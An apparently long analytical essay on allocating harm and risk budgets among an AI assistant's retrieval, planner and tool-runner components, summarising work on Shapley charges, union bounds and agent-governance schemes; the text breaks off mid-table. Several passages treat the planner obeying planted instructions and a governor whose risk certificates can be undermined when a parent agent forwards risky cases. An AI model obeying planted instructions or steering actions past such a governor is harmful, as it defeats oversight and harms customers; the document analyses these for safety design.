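The repair reduces the three contributions to 34, 40 and 25, so each team is charged 7 points after its rebate. The owners collect only 21 points in total, although the assistant still causes 60 points of harm. The repair lowers harm by 40 points but lowers the sum of the contributions by 79, because the interaction terms shrink in every team's charge.

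A different baseline reduces this error. The owners could start with fixed fees of 31, 47 and 22 and adjust each team's fee only for the effects of its own changes, measured by comparing the current system with the same system running that team's original version. After the planner's repair, its team pays 47 − 40 = 7, the other two still pay 31 and 22, and the charges sum to 60. These charges have Groves's form because the harm with a team's original version in place depends only on what the other teams have done.

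| | Today | Planner's faults halved | All faults halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 100 | 60 | 32.75 |
| Collected with fixed rebates | 100 | 21 | −30.25 |
| Collected with fees adjusted for each team's changes | 100 | 60 | 52.25 |

The adjusted fees match total harm as long as only one team has changed its component. When several teams repair faults that compound one another, the owners collect too much, because each repair prevents less harm once the others are in place. If the faults overlap instead, the owners collect too little. The mismatch is much larger with fixed rebates. If all three teams halved their fault levels, the owners would be paying them about 30 points a month while the assistant still caused 33 points of harm.

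Adjusted fees also remove existing teams' motive to block a useful launch. If the retrieval and planner teams pay 25 and 35 before the tool runner is added, they pay the same afterward, and the new team pays for the 40 points it adds. But the owners must keep the original versions available for testing, and the fees eventually go out of date. Teams also have less incentive to make a repair if they expect it to lower their next credit or raise their next fee.

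### Why firms allocate costs

Companies commonly allocate shared costs despite these problems. Zimmerman (1979), in *The Costs and Benefits of Cost Allocations*, suggested two reasons. One is that an allocated cost works like a lump-sum tax, which leaves managers with less to spend on perks. Cohen and Loeb (1987), in *Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation*, report the objections that the tax may drive managers to other employers, and that a charge unrelated to any shared cost isn't a cost allocation.

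Zimmerman's other reason is more relevant to AI components. When one department uses a shared service heavily, other departments wait longer and the company must expand the service sooner. These costs are hard to observe, so the company can use an allocated share of the service's budget as a proxy for them. An AI product might have a similar problem if staff review doubtful actions and every extra case from the planner delays cases from other components.

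An imperfect charge can still prevent the worst decisions. Without a charge, a team would launch a tool runner for any benefit. A Shapley charge of 22 stops the team from launching any that would earn it less than 22 points, so it wrongly launches only those that would earn between 22 and 40.

Cohen and Loeb proved more generally that when a firm can't observe its managers' effort or know their divisions' prospects, some allocation of the full cost leaves the firm better off than no allocation. Their proof doesn't show how to find that allocation, and the workable scheme they construct covers the full cost only approximately. *Cost Allocation Revisited* supports Zimmerman in the case of a shared computer system that slows down under heavy use, if users can report their needs anonymously. These models justify charging for shared costs, but they don't show that the charges have to match the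 total exactly.

Exact adding up matters most when someone has to pay a bill from the money collected. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) worked on such a problem at Cornell University. An organisation buys telephone service in bulk and has to recover the cost from many small users. The paper treats this as a game with infinitely many participants, as in the Aumann–Shapley rule, and calculates rates for an actual case. The rates were meant to be fair and cover all costs, which is a different aim from improving users' decisions. If a bulk discount makes each additional call cheap, charging users only the cost of an additional call leaves part of the bill unpaid. The assistant's owners would have a comparable bill if they used the teams' charges to compensate customers for harm.

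Bank capital charges are an example closer to the planner's repair. *A conflict resolution strategy for capital allocation?* reports that, according to Yadong Li of Barclays, individual traders had known of trades that would reduce the bank's overall risk-weighted assets but had no incentive to make them, because most of the benefit would have gone to other desks. Li also said that whenever a bank chooses an allocation method, every desk pushes for changes that improve its own return on capital. This is one person's account, but the incentives he describes are what we would expect from the arithmetic.

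Academic work on these rules has had little effect on practice, according to *Allocations of joint and common costs*. One explanation it offers is that the proposals often missed essential features of the situations where firms need to allocate costs.

### Hiding faults

Charges that encourage repairs also encourage teams to hide faults. Suppose the planner's team discovers a problem that raises the planner's true fault level by 10%, adding 8 points of harm. The table shows how the charges would change if the team reported it.

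| | Retrieval | Planner | Tool runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| With-and-without | +4.8 | +8 | +3 |
| Shapley | +2.1 | +4.7 | +1.2 |
| Fees adjusted for each team's changes | 0 | +8 | 0 |

(The last row assumes that a recent release by the planner's team caused the problem.) Under with-and-without and Shapley charging, the other two teams are also charged more if the problem is found, so no team has a reason to look for it. Interactions are especially likely to stay hidden, since finding a new one raises the charge of every team involved. The owners should therefore pay for joint tests from a central budget and have someone outside the teams run them.

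An AI team that is charged for its faults can easily keep quiet about one that no customer has noticed. Rasmusen (1987) quotes Mark Twain's view that France had so few railway accidents because somebody was punished for each one, but a railway can hardly conceal a crash. If the planner's team is charged 8 points for reporting a fault and the owners would find a hidden fault one time in four, the penalty for hiding it must exceed 32 points to make reporting the better choice. A milder option is to waive the charge for a limited time when a team reports its own fault, which gives it time to make the repair.

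Holmström (2016) describes meeting this problem in his first job in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. A Finnish company with 20 to 30 factories hired him to run a planning model to guide its investments. The factories were slow to supply data, and their managers wanted to know what numbers to enter to get enough money for their own plans. He concluded that the project was misguided and proposed smaller models to help each factory with its own planning.

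His later work explains why strong incentives can do damage even when the measurements are accurate. When employees have several tasks, rewarding the one that is easy to measure draws their effort away from the others. At Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. After the United States introduced test-based incentives for schools, investigators found cheating at 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined.

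A planner's team whose charge depends on a fixed set of test attacks has the same temptation to train the planner to resist those attacks and neglect any that the tests leave out. Holmström shows that a weaker incentive on the measured task can improve work on the unmeasured one, because employees lose less reward when they spend time on it. It is best to offer no incentive on either task if the two compete directly for the same time and the unmeasured one is essential but can't be measured at all.

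Holmström also argues that pay should depend only on things that reveal what an employee did. In his example, an insured householder who can make a burglary less likely but can't affect how much a burglar takes should pay a fixed amount after a burglary, however large the loss. Similarly, if the planner obeys a planted instruction to transfer money, the size of the customer's balance is no evidence of how carefully the planner's team worked. The owners should therefore charge the team the average harm from incidents of that kind, rather than the amount stolen.

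Some charging rules reward teams for reorganising instead of fixing their components. In *To split or not to split*, Tsanakas (2007) studies risk measures under which capital can rise faster than the size of a portfolio. If capital were the square of a position's size, for example, a position of 10 would need 100 units, while ten separate firms with a position of 1 each would need only 10 units in total for the same combined losses. Tsanakas shows that straight-path charges based on such measures can reward splitting a portfolio into ever smaller pieces, unless splitting is itself costly. AI owners who charge extra for large totals therefore need to stop teams from registering one product as several.

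### Sharing responsibility

The simplest alternative is to make all the teams responsible for the total, but if the three teams shared the charge equally, the planner's repair would save its team only 13.3 points, even less than under the Shapley value.

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested this kind of sharing in experiments with 408 paid volunteers. Each member of a six-person group chose an effort level between 0 and 100. An extra unit of effort earned the group 1.5, and an effort of *e* cost the member *e*²/100. The group did best if everyone chose 75. With equal sharing, each member received only 0.25 for an extra unit, so a selfish member would choose 12.5. The volunteers' choices approached that level as the experiment neared its end. (By the same formula, someone who kept 59% of the gain, as the planner's team does under the Shapley value,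 would choose 44.)

Groups that worked hard under one pay scheme tended to keep working hard under the next. Monitoring individuals also produced high effort, but only when the chance of detection was high. Teams competing for fixed prizes produced more on average than teams under any target-based scheme.

Competition is riskier when teams' components interact, because the teams need each other's help. *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams* (2024) found that a larger bonus for outperforming colleagues didn't increase effort enough to make up for the help colleagues stopped giving each other. If the assistant's owners rewarded the team with the lowest fault level, the planner's team would gain nothing by warning the retrieval team about a new kind of planted instruction.

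Shared rewards look better in workplace studies than in theory. *Comparisons of the effects of individual and collective performance-related pay on performance* (Wood, Leoni and Ladley, 2023) reviews studies that compared individual rewards with collective ones, such as team bonuses and profit-sharing. Collective rewards, alone or combined with individual ones, were associated with higher performance, and no study found that individual rewards did better. The few studies that looked for reasons suggest that collective rewards work better when tasks depend on one another and that they encourage cooperation and new ideas. Nalbantian and Schotter's volunteers could only choose a number, so they couldn't help each other in these ways. But some of the workplace studies compared firms at a single point in time, and successful firms may be more likely to share their profits.

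Money may also matter less than either approach assumes. *Financial Incentives and Performance*, by Cala, Havranek and colleagues, combined 1,568 estimates from economics research and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. In field experiments, the corrected effect of financial incentives on performance was zero or tiny. Those experiments mostly concern people's own pay, whereas a charge on a team's budget can determine whether it has the engineers to make a repair. Still, the owners shouldn't assume that a team will respond to a charge just because it has a financial reason to.

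Putting interacting components under one team gives better incentives than dividing a charge between separate teams. Suppose the owners merge the retrieval and planner teams and charge the merged team its Shapley share. Its charge is 75 points today and would fall to 42.5 after the planner's repair. The saving of 32.5 exceeds the repair's cost of 30, so the team makes the repair, and the charges still sum to the system total. Members of the merged team also have no reason to hide an interaction from each other or argue about whose component caused it.

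Merging doesn't correct the tool runner's incentive, because its charge rises only from 22 to 25 and a launch that earns 30 still looks worthwhile. The owners can decide on this launch themselves without using a charge, since they know from the joint tests that it would add 40 points of harm and can compare that with the benefit. Charges are more useful where the teams know something the owners don't, such as what a repair would cost.

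## Turning shares into limits for each component

The owners could turn today's shares into limits by scaling them down. The assistant's total has to fall from 100 points to 60, so each team's limit would be 60% of its Shapley share. The table shows what happens to these limits when the planner's team halves its fault level, which is enough to bring the total to 60.

| | Share today | Limit | Share after the planner's repair | Result |
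|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 31 | 18.6 | 20.5 | 1.9 over |
| Planner | 47 | 28.2 | 23.5 | 4.7 under |
| Tool runner | 22 | 13.2 | 16 | 2.8 over |
| Sum | 100 | 60 | 60 | total met |

The assistant meets its total, but two of the three teams are over their limits. Scaled limits are safe because the shares add up to the total, so a system in which every team complies can't exceed 60 points. But they also reject many systems that are safe enough. If the company instead replaced retrieval with its reference version, the total would fall to 42. The tool runner's share would be 16, still over its limit, while the planner's share would be 26, within its limit even though its team had changed nothing. Even if all three teams cut their fault levels by the same 26%, which would bring the total to 60, the planner's share would be 28.8, slightly over its limit.

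Each share includes part of the interaction terms, which depend on other teams' components. The retrieval team can therefore start passing or failing without changing its service, and it can't work out how good its next version has to be.

### The cheapest way to reach the total

Scaled limits also ignore how much effort repairs take. Suppose each halving of a component's fault level takes a fixed amount of effort every month: 20 points for retrieval, 30 for the planner and 40 for the tool runner. Halving retrieval's faults twice, to a quarter of today's level, would then take 40 points a month.

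Let C_A(*a*) be the monthly cost of keeping retrieval at fault level *a*, and define C_B(*b*) and C_C(*c*) in the same way. The owners want to minimise

C_A(*a*) + C_B(*b*) + C_C(*c*), subject to F(*a*, *b*, *c*) ≤ 60

The standard method adds *λ*(F − 60) to the cost, where *λ* is a price on harm, and looks for levels at which no small change lowers the sum. For retrieval, this requires

−C_A′(*a*) / (∂F/∂*a*) = *λ*

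The numerator is the cost of lowering retrieval's fault level slightly, per unit of fault level, and the denominator is the harm this avoids, so the left side is retrieval's cost per point of harm avoided. The same equation holds for the planner and the tool runner with the same *λ*, so every team that makes repairs should stop at the same cost per point. If retrieval were paying 2 for its last point and the planner 1, the company could save money by having the planner do slightly more and retrieval slightly less. A team whose first repair costs more than *λ* per point should make no repairs.

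The *shadow price* of risk, *λ*, is the cost the company would save by loosening the total limit by one point. The table compares four ways of reaching 60 points.

| Plan | Retrieval's level | Planner's level | Tool runner's level | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0.69 | 0.66 | 1 | 28.6 |
| Planner's repair only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 30 |
| Scaled Shapley limits | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 38.5 |
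| Equal percentage cuts | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 39.0 |

In the cheapest plan, the retrieval and planner teams each spend about 1.0 on their last point of harm avoided. The tool runner's team makes no repairs, because its first would cost 2.2 per point. Under the scaled Shapley limits, the tool runner's team has to spend 2.7 on its last point while the retrieval team spends 0.9, and the company spends 35% more for the same total reduction in harm.

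The company values a point of harm at one point of cost, so a shadow price of 1.0 means the limit of 60 is about as strict as the company would choose for itself. At a shadow price of 3, the limit would force the company to spend three times what it thinks preventing the last point of harm is worth. Such a limit may still be right if the people harmed are outside the company.

None of the attribution rules uses repair costs. If halving the tool runner's faults cost 10 points instead of 40, the cheapest plan would halve them and cut the planner's by only 11%, but every rule would still give the same shares of today's harm. Euler figures are the most useful here because they are based on rates of change. If each successive halving of a component's faults costs the same amount, the cheapest plan makes the Euler figures of the repaired components proportional to their costs per halving. With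 the original costs, the cheapest plan gives Euler figures of 28.8 for retrieval and 43.1 for the planner, which matches the ratio of their costs per halving, 20 and 30 points.

A plan that equalizes the teams' costs per point isn't always the cheapest. Suppose harm is just 30*ab*, the limit is 15 points, and each team's cost is 30 times the fraction of its faults that it removes. If both teams cut their levels to 0.71, they pay the same per point, and the total cost is 17.6. If one team halves its level and the other does nothing, the total is 15. When faults compound, concentrating repairs in one component can cost less, because removing its faults also makes the other's less harmful. (This can't happen with the costs in the table, which rise steeply as faults become rarer.) The owners should therefore work out the cost of a few one-sided plans before they settle on a balanced one.

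### What the limits should apply to

The most practical limits are on each component's own fault level. The owners could use the levels from the cheapest plan: 0.69 for retrieval, 0.66 for the planner and 1 for the tool runner. Each team can then check its own compliance, and no other team's release can put it in breach. No coefficient in F is negative, so lower fault levels never raise the total. The assistant therefore stays within 60 points if every team stays within its limit.

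This argument fails if one fault can hide another. For example, a faulty planner that ignores most documents also ignores most planted instructions, so repairing it could increase harm. The owners of such a system should calculate F for every combination of components at zero or at their limits (eight combinations for three components). Since F is linear in each level, its highest value within the limits always occurs at one of these combinations.

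Fault-level limits are rigid, though. Repairing the planner alone would meet the total but leave retrieval above its limit of 0.69. The owners can reduce this problem by approving several sets of limits in advance. One set could limit retrieval to 0.69 and the planner to 0.66, and another could limit retrieval to 1 and the planner to 0.5, with the third component at 1 in both. All the teams must then use the same set at the same time, because the planner at 0.66 and retrieval at 1 would together produce about 73 points.

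Limits on pairs of components give teams more freedom. In the cheapest plan, the interaction term for retrieval and the planner is 13.7 points. A limit of 13.7 on that term allows any levels whose product is at most 0.46, so the two teams can decide who does the work. A pair limit also applies directly to an event that testers can reproduce, such as the planner obeying a planted instruction, much as aviation limits apply to failure conditions. But two teams share each limit, and each can wait for the other to act. Ten components also have 45 pairs to limit, and pair limits leave out the three-way term, which is 8.2 points in the cheapest plan.

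For the assistant, it seems best to set a limit on each fault level, test the whole system against 60 points, and add a pair limit only for retrieval and the planner, which have the largest interaction. The owners should subtract the reserve for untested interactions before setting any of these.

### Adding failure probabilities

Most recent methods for AI systems divide a probability of failure instead of an average amount of harm. They rely on the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

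If two components each cause a harmful failure in 1% of tasks, at most 2% of tasks will have a harmful failure from either component, however the failures are related. A team can therefore use this bound without measuring correlations.

The union bound doesn't solve compounding harm. It covers only listed events, and lists drawn up from separate component tests would leave out the assistant's 60 points of interaction harm. The bound also ignores severity. Two failures in the same task may do far more damage than the same failures in separate tasks, even though the probability that at least one occurs is lower when they coincide.

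### Dividing an error budget among models

The union bound becomes an exact sum when no two components can be responsible for the same error. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to divide an error budget among three language models. The cheapest model answers each question first. If its confidence is above a threshold, the system accepts its answer; otherwise, the question passes to the next model.

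Each stage's contribution is the fraction of all questions for which the system accepts a wrong answer at that stage. If a stage accepts answers to 10 questions out of 100 and 2 are wrong, its error rate is 20% but its contribution is 2%. The system accepts at most one answer per question, so the contributions add up to the total, even if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

The method has three steps, and each uses separate data:

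1. Divide the budget in up to eight ways, and for each one find confidence thresholds that keep every stage within its limit on the first set of data. The eight rules combine three adjustments, which give more of the budget to stages that are cheaper to run, that fewer questions reach, or that make more errors.
2. Choose the division with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy.
3. Test each stage on new questions. A stage that accepts *m* wrong answers in *n* questions passes if (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than its limit. If any stage fails, the company uses a fallback system instead.

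Sun and colleagues proved that the expected rate of accepted errors then stays within the total budget, provided that future questions resemble the test questions. The guarantee holds on average over possible test sets, so a particular system that passes may still exceed the budget.

Their main results use a budget of 0.45, which allows the system to accept wrong answers to 45% of questions, far too many for most uses. The smallest budgets that passed were 0.35 on MMLU (general knowledge), 0.30 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 0.40 on HellaSwag (everyday situations). The table shows accuracy and cost at 0.45, with a simple routing system's cost on each benchmark set to 1.

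| Benchmark | Accuracy, divided budget | Cost | Accuracy, single total limit | Cost | Accuracy, middle model alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 82.0% | 1.20 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 1.11 | 74.7% | 1.12 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 1.11 | 63.0% | 1.59 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

Dividing the budget gave slightly higher accuracy than certifying only the total, with two to six more correct answers on each 300-question test. The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the three-model cascade on every benchmark, so there is little reason to use the cascade with these models.

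As with the assistant, the way the budget is divided affects what the system costs to run. Giving more of it to the cheaper stages cut costs by 13% to 33% compared with an equal split, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3 percentage points.

The problem with separate limits also appeared in the experiments. On GSM8K with a budget of 0.25, the system failed certification because the third stage's test figure was 0.0312, above its limit of 0.0307, even though the figures for all stages summed to 0.18, well within the budget.

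This method handles dependent failures fully and avoids compounding harm by design, because only one model's answer reaches the user. In the assistant, by contrast, retrieval, the planner and the tool runner all contribute to the same action. The method also counts fallback answers as zero risk, even when they are wrong. It suits common errors better than rare harms, because a stage with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would need at least 99,999 test questions without an accepted error.

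### Charging when an agent receives authority

Some AI agents create further agents while they work, so the owners can't list all the components in advance. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a shared budget for this case, called Progressive Risk Vesting. New agents start in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where they can't cause the harm in question. A separate program, the governor, deducts from the budget only when it lets an agent do something with real effects. In a bank, for example, the governor would deduct from the budget when an agent carries out a transfer, but not when it drafts one.

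Let *δ* be the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe during the whole task. Before approving action *i*, the governor needs a *certificate*, an upper bound *aᵢ* on the probability that the action causes a catastrophe. If H*ᵢ* is that catastrophe, the certificate must satisfy

P(H*ᵢ* | everything known before approval) ≤ *aᵢ*

The governor blocks any action that would raise the total deductions above *δ*. By the union bound, the probability that any catastrophe occurs is then at most *δ*. This holds however the agents' failures are related, and even if the number of agents isn't fixed in advance.

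The condition on the certificate is difficult to meet. Suppose half of the proposed actions are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A monitor that reports 1% for every action is right on average. But if the parent agent tends to forward the difficult cases, all the approved actions may come from the dangerous half. Five of them would use up a 5% budget, but the true chance of a catastrophe would be 9.6% if they are independent. Wang therefore requires the certificate to account for all the information used to select the action, but doesn't say how to calculate one.

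In principle, the method can account for compounding harm, because what is known before approval includes the permissions already granted. Permission to send emails is more dangerous if another agent can already read confidential files, and a valid certificate would reflect that. All the added risk from the interaction would then count against the later request, as it does when components are assigned shares in order of arrival. If the certificate is calculated for the request in isolation, it leaves out this added risk.

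The evidence consists of calculations and simulations that used invented numbers and no real agents. In 100,000 test episodes, a parent chose one of several candidates using a noisy score. The risk budget was 5% and each deduction was 1%, so deducting for every candidate created limited the parent to five. Deducting only for the selected candidate allowed more, and the average result improved by 5.75% with 14 candidates. The improvement follows largely from the assumption that sandboxed candidates carry no risk.

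Another of Wang's calculations shows why limiting each agent's risk isn't enough if the number of agents can grow. It assumes that every agent with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and that the number of later generations is unlimited.

| Average number of new agents to which each agent passes authority | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.7% |
| 1.4 | 51.9% |

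In the last case, making each agent 500 times safer lowers the chance only to 51.1%, because the number of agents can grow without limit. A shared budget prevents this by stopping approvals once it runs out. Wang also derives shadow prices for risk and computing time, which a system could use to decide which requests are worth a deduction from the budget.

### Searching for the best division

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) lets an algorithm choose how to divide the budget. It considers tasks that more than one sequence of agents could complete, such as flying a drone to a room that has two routes to it. Each agent has a loss, for example how close it came to an obstacle, and a sequence's loss is the largest loss of any agent in it. The aim is to find the sequence with the lowest value-at-risk, the smallest threshold that its loss exceeds with probability at most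 *α*.

The algorithm splits *α* into small units and tries different ways of allocating them among the agents. An agent with a budget of 2% gets the loss threshold that it exceeded in 2% of test runs. By the union bound, the highest of the agents' thresholds bounds the risk of the whole sequence. To avoid checking every combination, the algorithm works forward one agent at a time and keeps only the best result for each amount of budget used so far.

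For one sequence of eight agents, the algorithm divided a total risk budget of 10% into 1.6%, 0%, 1%, 2.3%, 1.9%, 1.1%, 0.7% and 1.4%, where an equal split would have given each 1.25%. The algorithm found the same best sequence as an exhaustive search on every benchmark, and its risk estimates were within a couple of percentage points. These agents were controllers trained by trial and error for simulated navigation and object handling. The results may not carry over to language models, whose losses are harder to score.

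When the agents' losses are dependent, the bound is still valid but too cautious. In an artificial test, the estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation of about 0.5, but not when the losses were perfectly correlated. Shabadi and Alur need independence only to prove that the estimates are close to the best possible.

Taking the largest loss excludes most compounding harm. It would set the combined harm from retrieval and the planner at 20 points, the larger of their stand-alone harms, instead of 60. The method includes some interactions because each agent's input is the previous agent's output. If retrieval supplies a planted instruction and the planner obeys it, the harm can appear in the planner's loss. But the method can't represent two moderate losses that add up to a severe one.

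### Budgets for data, hardware and models

CENTRY is less direct. Banerjee and Raju divide the total among datasets, hardware and models, then monitor the running system and estimate how much risk each of the three is causing. If one exceeds its budget, CENTRY can restrict it, for example by disabling an unreliable source of documents. They note that a system can meet its total while one component is over budget, as happened with the planner's repair, and they aim to keep every component within its own limit.

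One of their theorems uses the union bound to divide a permitted probability of failure. If the owners accept a 5% chance that any of the three components goes over budget during ten time steps, they can allow each component a 5%/30 ≈ 0.17% chance of going over budget at each step. This division is valid even if the failures are dependent, provided that CENTRY's estimated probabilities are accurate or too high.

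CENTRY treats compounding harm as an error term, *ε*. If the system's total risk never exceeds the sum of the component risks by more than *ε*, CENTRY can guarantee that the total stays within the sum of the budgets plus *ε*. If the assistant's component risks are stand-alone harms, the interaction terms make *ε* 60 points. Budgets that sum to 60 would then guarantee only a limit of 120, and guaranteeing a limit of 60 would leave the owners no budget to divide. They could avoid the error term by including the interactions in each component's risk, but then the limits would apply to attributed shares, and one team's release could put another over its limit. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that complex systems may need an explicit estimate of the interaction term. Their only numerical test is a worked example with invented probabilities, so there is no evidence yet of how well CENTRY assigns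 risk to components in practice.

### A market for risk

All these methods still require finding out what repairs cost. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) uses a price to avoid collecting every agent's costs centrally. In its example, two unpiloted aircraft, a water tanker and a reconnaissance plane, fight a forest fire, and the mission fails if either is lost. Both work better at low altitude, where the risk is higher, but the tanker gains more from flying low. If the total permitted risk is, say, 0.1%, the tanker should therefore get most of it.

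A central program sets a price *p* for risk. Each aircraft reports the amount of risk Δ that minimises its own cost plus *p*Δ. The program raises the price if the reported amounts add up to more than the total risk budget and lowers it if they add up to less. It stops when the sum equals the budget, and the final price is the shadow price of risk.

Suppose the tanker's cost is 9/Δ and the other aircraft's is 1/Δ, where Δ is the risk allotted to each aircraft in hundredths of a percent, and they have 10 units to divide. At a price of 0.25, the tanker requests 6 units and the other aircraft requests 2, leaving 2 unused. At 0.16, they request 7.5 and 2.5, which uses all 10. The total cost is then 1.6, compared with 2.0 for an equal split. In simulations with eight agents, this method took 37.5 seconds on average, while a central program that solved the whole problem at once took 318.5 seconds.

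The market relies on the union bound, so it allows the aircraft's failures to be correlated. But Ono and Williams assume that the agents aren't linked through their constraints, and each unit of risk uses the same amount of the total no matter which agent takes it. In the assistant, the harm that retrieval's faults cause depends on the planner's fault level, so a single price for harm isn't enough. The owners also have to tell each team how much harm its fault level currently causes.

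Teams whose faults compound should adjust one at a time. Suppose the owners announce the correct price of 1.0 and all three teams respond at once, using the previous month's harm rates. The retrieval and planner teams both see high rates and cut their faults too far, so the total falls to 45 points. The rates are then much lower, so both teams cut their monthly spending, and the total rises to 72. It then moves to 54, 64 and 57 before settling near 60. If the retrieval team responds first and the owners recalculate the rates before the planner team responds, the total is 58 after the first round and 59 after the second.

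### When teams should be allowed to trade limits

Trading is simple when limits add up. For example, after the planner's repair, its share is 4.7 points under its scaled Shapley limit. If the planner's team transfers 1.9 points to retrieval and 2.8 to the tool runner, every team complies and the limits still sum to 60. The planner's team could also charge for the transfer to recover part of the benefit that its repair gave the others. Progressive Risk Vesting similarly lets an agent pass part of its remaining budget to the agents it creates.

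Fault levels can't be traded one for one. Suppose that after the planner's repair, retrieval's level falls by 0.1 and the planner's rises by 0.1. The total rises from 60 points to 64.1. At the levels before this trade, harm rises by 80 points per unit of the planner's level but only 34 per unit of retrieval's, so the planner's level should be allowed to rise by only 0.1 × 34/80 = 0.0425. The total is then 59.8.

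That trade leaves the total slightly below 60 because the faults compound. When one level rises and the other falls, their product grows by less than the current rates predict. For overlapping faults, whose interaction term is negative, the same calculation leaves the total slightly too high. The owners should therefore calculate F at the proposed levels before they approve any trade. They should also approve trades one at a time, because each trade changes the rates for the next.

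Some limits shouldn't be tradable. If retrieval failures leak medical records and tool runner failures lose money, a trade between the two components may keep the total number of points constant while moving harm from one group of people to another. Limits on catastrophic failures should also stay fixed, like aviation's ban on designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic.

A full market also needs more participants than the assistant has. The simulated aircraft take the price as given and report their true demand. A planner's team that knows it is the main seller, however, could hold back its spare limit to raise the price. With three teams, the owners would do better to ask each for its repair costs, check the answers against past work, and approve individual trades. A market makes more sense when dozens of teams have similar limits and their components rarely interact.

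## Recalculating and checking the budget

Shares and limits describe the versions that the owners tested. One team's release can change every team's share, as the planner's repair showed. Suppose that over one quarter, the planner's team halves the planner's fault level, while new permissions raise the tool runner's to 1.5. The retrieval service stays the same. Total harm falls from 100 points to 72.5.

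| Shapley share | Retrieval | Planner | Tool runner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the quarter | 31 | 47 | 22 | 100 |
| End of the quarter | 22 | 26.5 | 24 | 72.5 |
| Change | −9 | −20.5 | +2 | −27.5 |

Retrieval's share falls by 9 points although its team changed nothing. The tool runner's share rises by only 2 points, although its new permissions add at least 12.5 points of harm. Comparing old and new shares therefore doesn't show the effect of each release.

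### Dividing the change among the releases

To find that out, the owners can divide the change itself, using the old versions as the reference. This requires two extra runs. The new planner with the old tool runner gives 60 points, and the old planner with the new tool runner gives 120.

| Order of replacement | Retrieval | Planner | Tool runner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New planner first | 0 | −40 | +12.5 | −27.5 |
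| New tool runner first | 0 | −47.5 | +20 | −27.5 |
| Average | 0 | −43.75 | +16.25 | −27.5 |

Both orders account for the whole change but split it differently, because the new permissions do less damage once the planner is better. Averaging the two splits gives the Shapley value of the change, which assigns exactly zero to retrieval. This calculation needs the old versions of the components but no fault-free versions.

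*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the same procedure for banks' forecasts of credit losses. Between two annual forecasts, the loans, the economic scenario, the models and the managers' assumptions may all change. Analysts usually replace the inputs in a single order. Averaging over every order instead takes at most 2ᵏ − 2 extra runs for *k* changed inputs, because the first and last runs already exist.

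However, every mixed run has to use versions that work together. If a new model can't read the old data file, Mei and Lin would treat the model and the data as one input. The assistant's owners would have to do the same with the planner and the tool runner if the new planner wrote its instructions in a format that the old tool runner couldn't read. When there are more inputs, Mei and Lin suggest sampling orderings of the inputs, pairing each ordering with its reverse to reduce the error, and recording the orderings so that others can repeat the analysis. They compare how much work each method takes and what it requires, but report no results from real forecasts.

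In *Profit and loss attribution*, Flaig and Junike (2023) used market data from 2003 to 2022 to measure how much the order in which factors are changed affects the result. They split the yearly gain or loss on an American corporate bond, held by a European investor, among interest rates, credit spreads and the exchange rate. Changing each factor alone from its starting value left an average of 0.3% to 0.4% of the bond's face value unexplained, and 2.4% in 2020 when they used quarterly steps. Changing the factors one after another left nothing unexplained, but the amount attributed to the exchange rate in 2022, again with quarterly steps, varied by 1.9 percentage points depending on the order. Averaging the results over all six possible orders also left nothing unexplained, and it removed the dependence on order.

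Another possible remedy is to divide the period into shorter steps, an approach discussed in *On the decomposition of an insurer's profits and losses* (2021). Junike, Stier and Christiansen (2022) proved in *Sequential decompositions at their limit* that the results converge as the steps shrink if the total depends smoothly on the factors. Flaig and Junike found that monthly and daily steps gave averaged results within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

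Software releases are abrupt changes, so using shorter steps only reproduces the order of the releases. If the planner's release came in February and the tool runner's in March, the planner is assigned −40 and the tool runner +12.5. Those figures are the right ones for deciding whether to approve the March release. The average is fairer for comparing the two teams' work over the quarter because it doesn't reward a team for releasing second.

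### Shares that move when the system doesn't

Shares can also change when the owners recalculate them from different data. Boonen (2019), in *Static and dynamic risk capital allocations with the Euler rule*, simulated a firm with three equally risky divisions, the third of which tends to gain when the others lose. Boonen ran 10,000 simulations, each covering 10,000 days of losses (about 40 years), and measured risk as the 99.5% value-at-risk. In theory, the Euler shares are 29.1%, 29.1% and 0% of a division's value. A proportional rule, which scales the stand-alone risks, gives each division 19.4%.

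The estimated Euler shares varied far more than the proportional ones. Value-at-risk estimated from past data is the loss on one particular day, and the Euler rule splits the total according to what each division lost that day. In Boonen's set-up, the third division's loss on that day has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points around its correct share of zero. A longer history wouldn't help, because the share would still come from one day. Expected shortfall at the 99% level uses the worst 100 days, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1.6 points.

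Boonen also recalculated the shares every year for ten years, each time replacing the oldest 250 days of data with 250 new ones. Only 2.5% of the data changed each time and the underlying risks stayed the same, but the Euler shares moved irregularly. The proportional shares stayed smooth, but that doesn't make them accurate. The proportional rule gives the third division as large a share as the others even though that division offsets the others' losses, and Boonen uses the rule only as a benchmark.

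Guo and colleagues tested the stability of about 40 variants of allocation rules on 50,000 loss scenarios from a natural-catastrophe reinsurer. They grouped its business into four lines. The table shows three of the variants, all at the 95% level.

| Basis for the shares | Earthquake | Storm and flood | Fire and crop | Terror and casualty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
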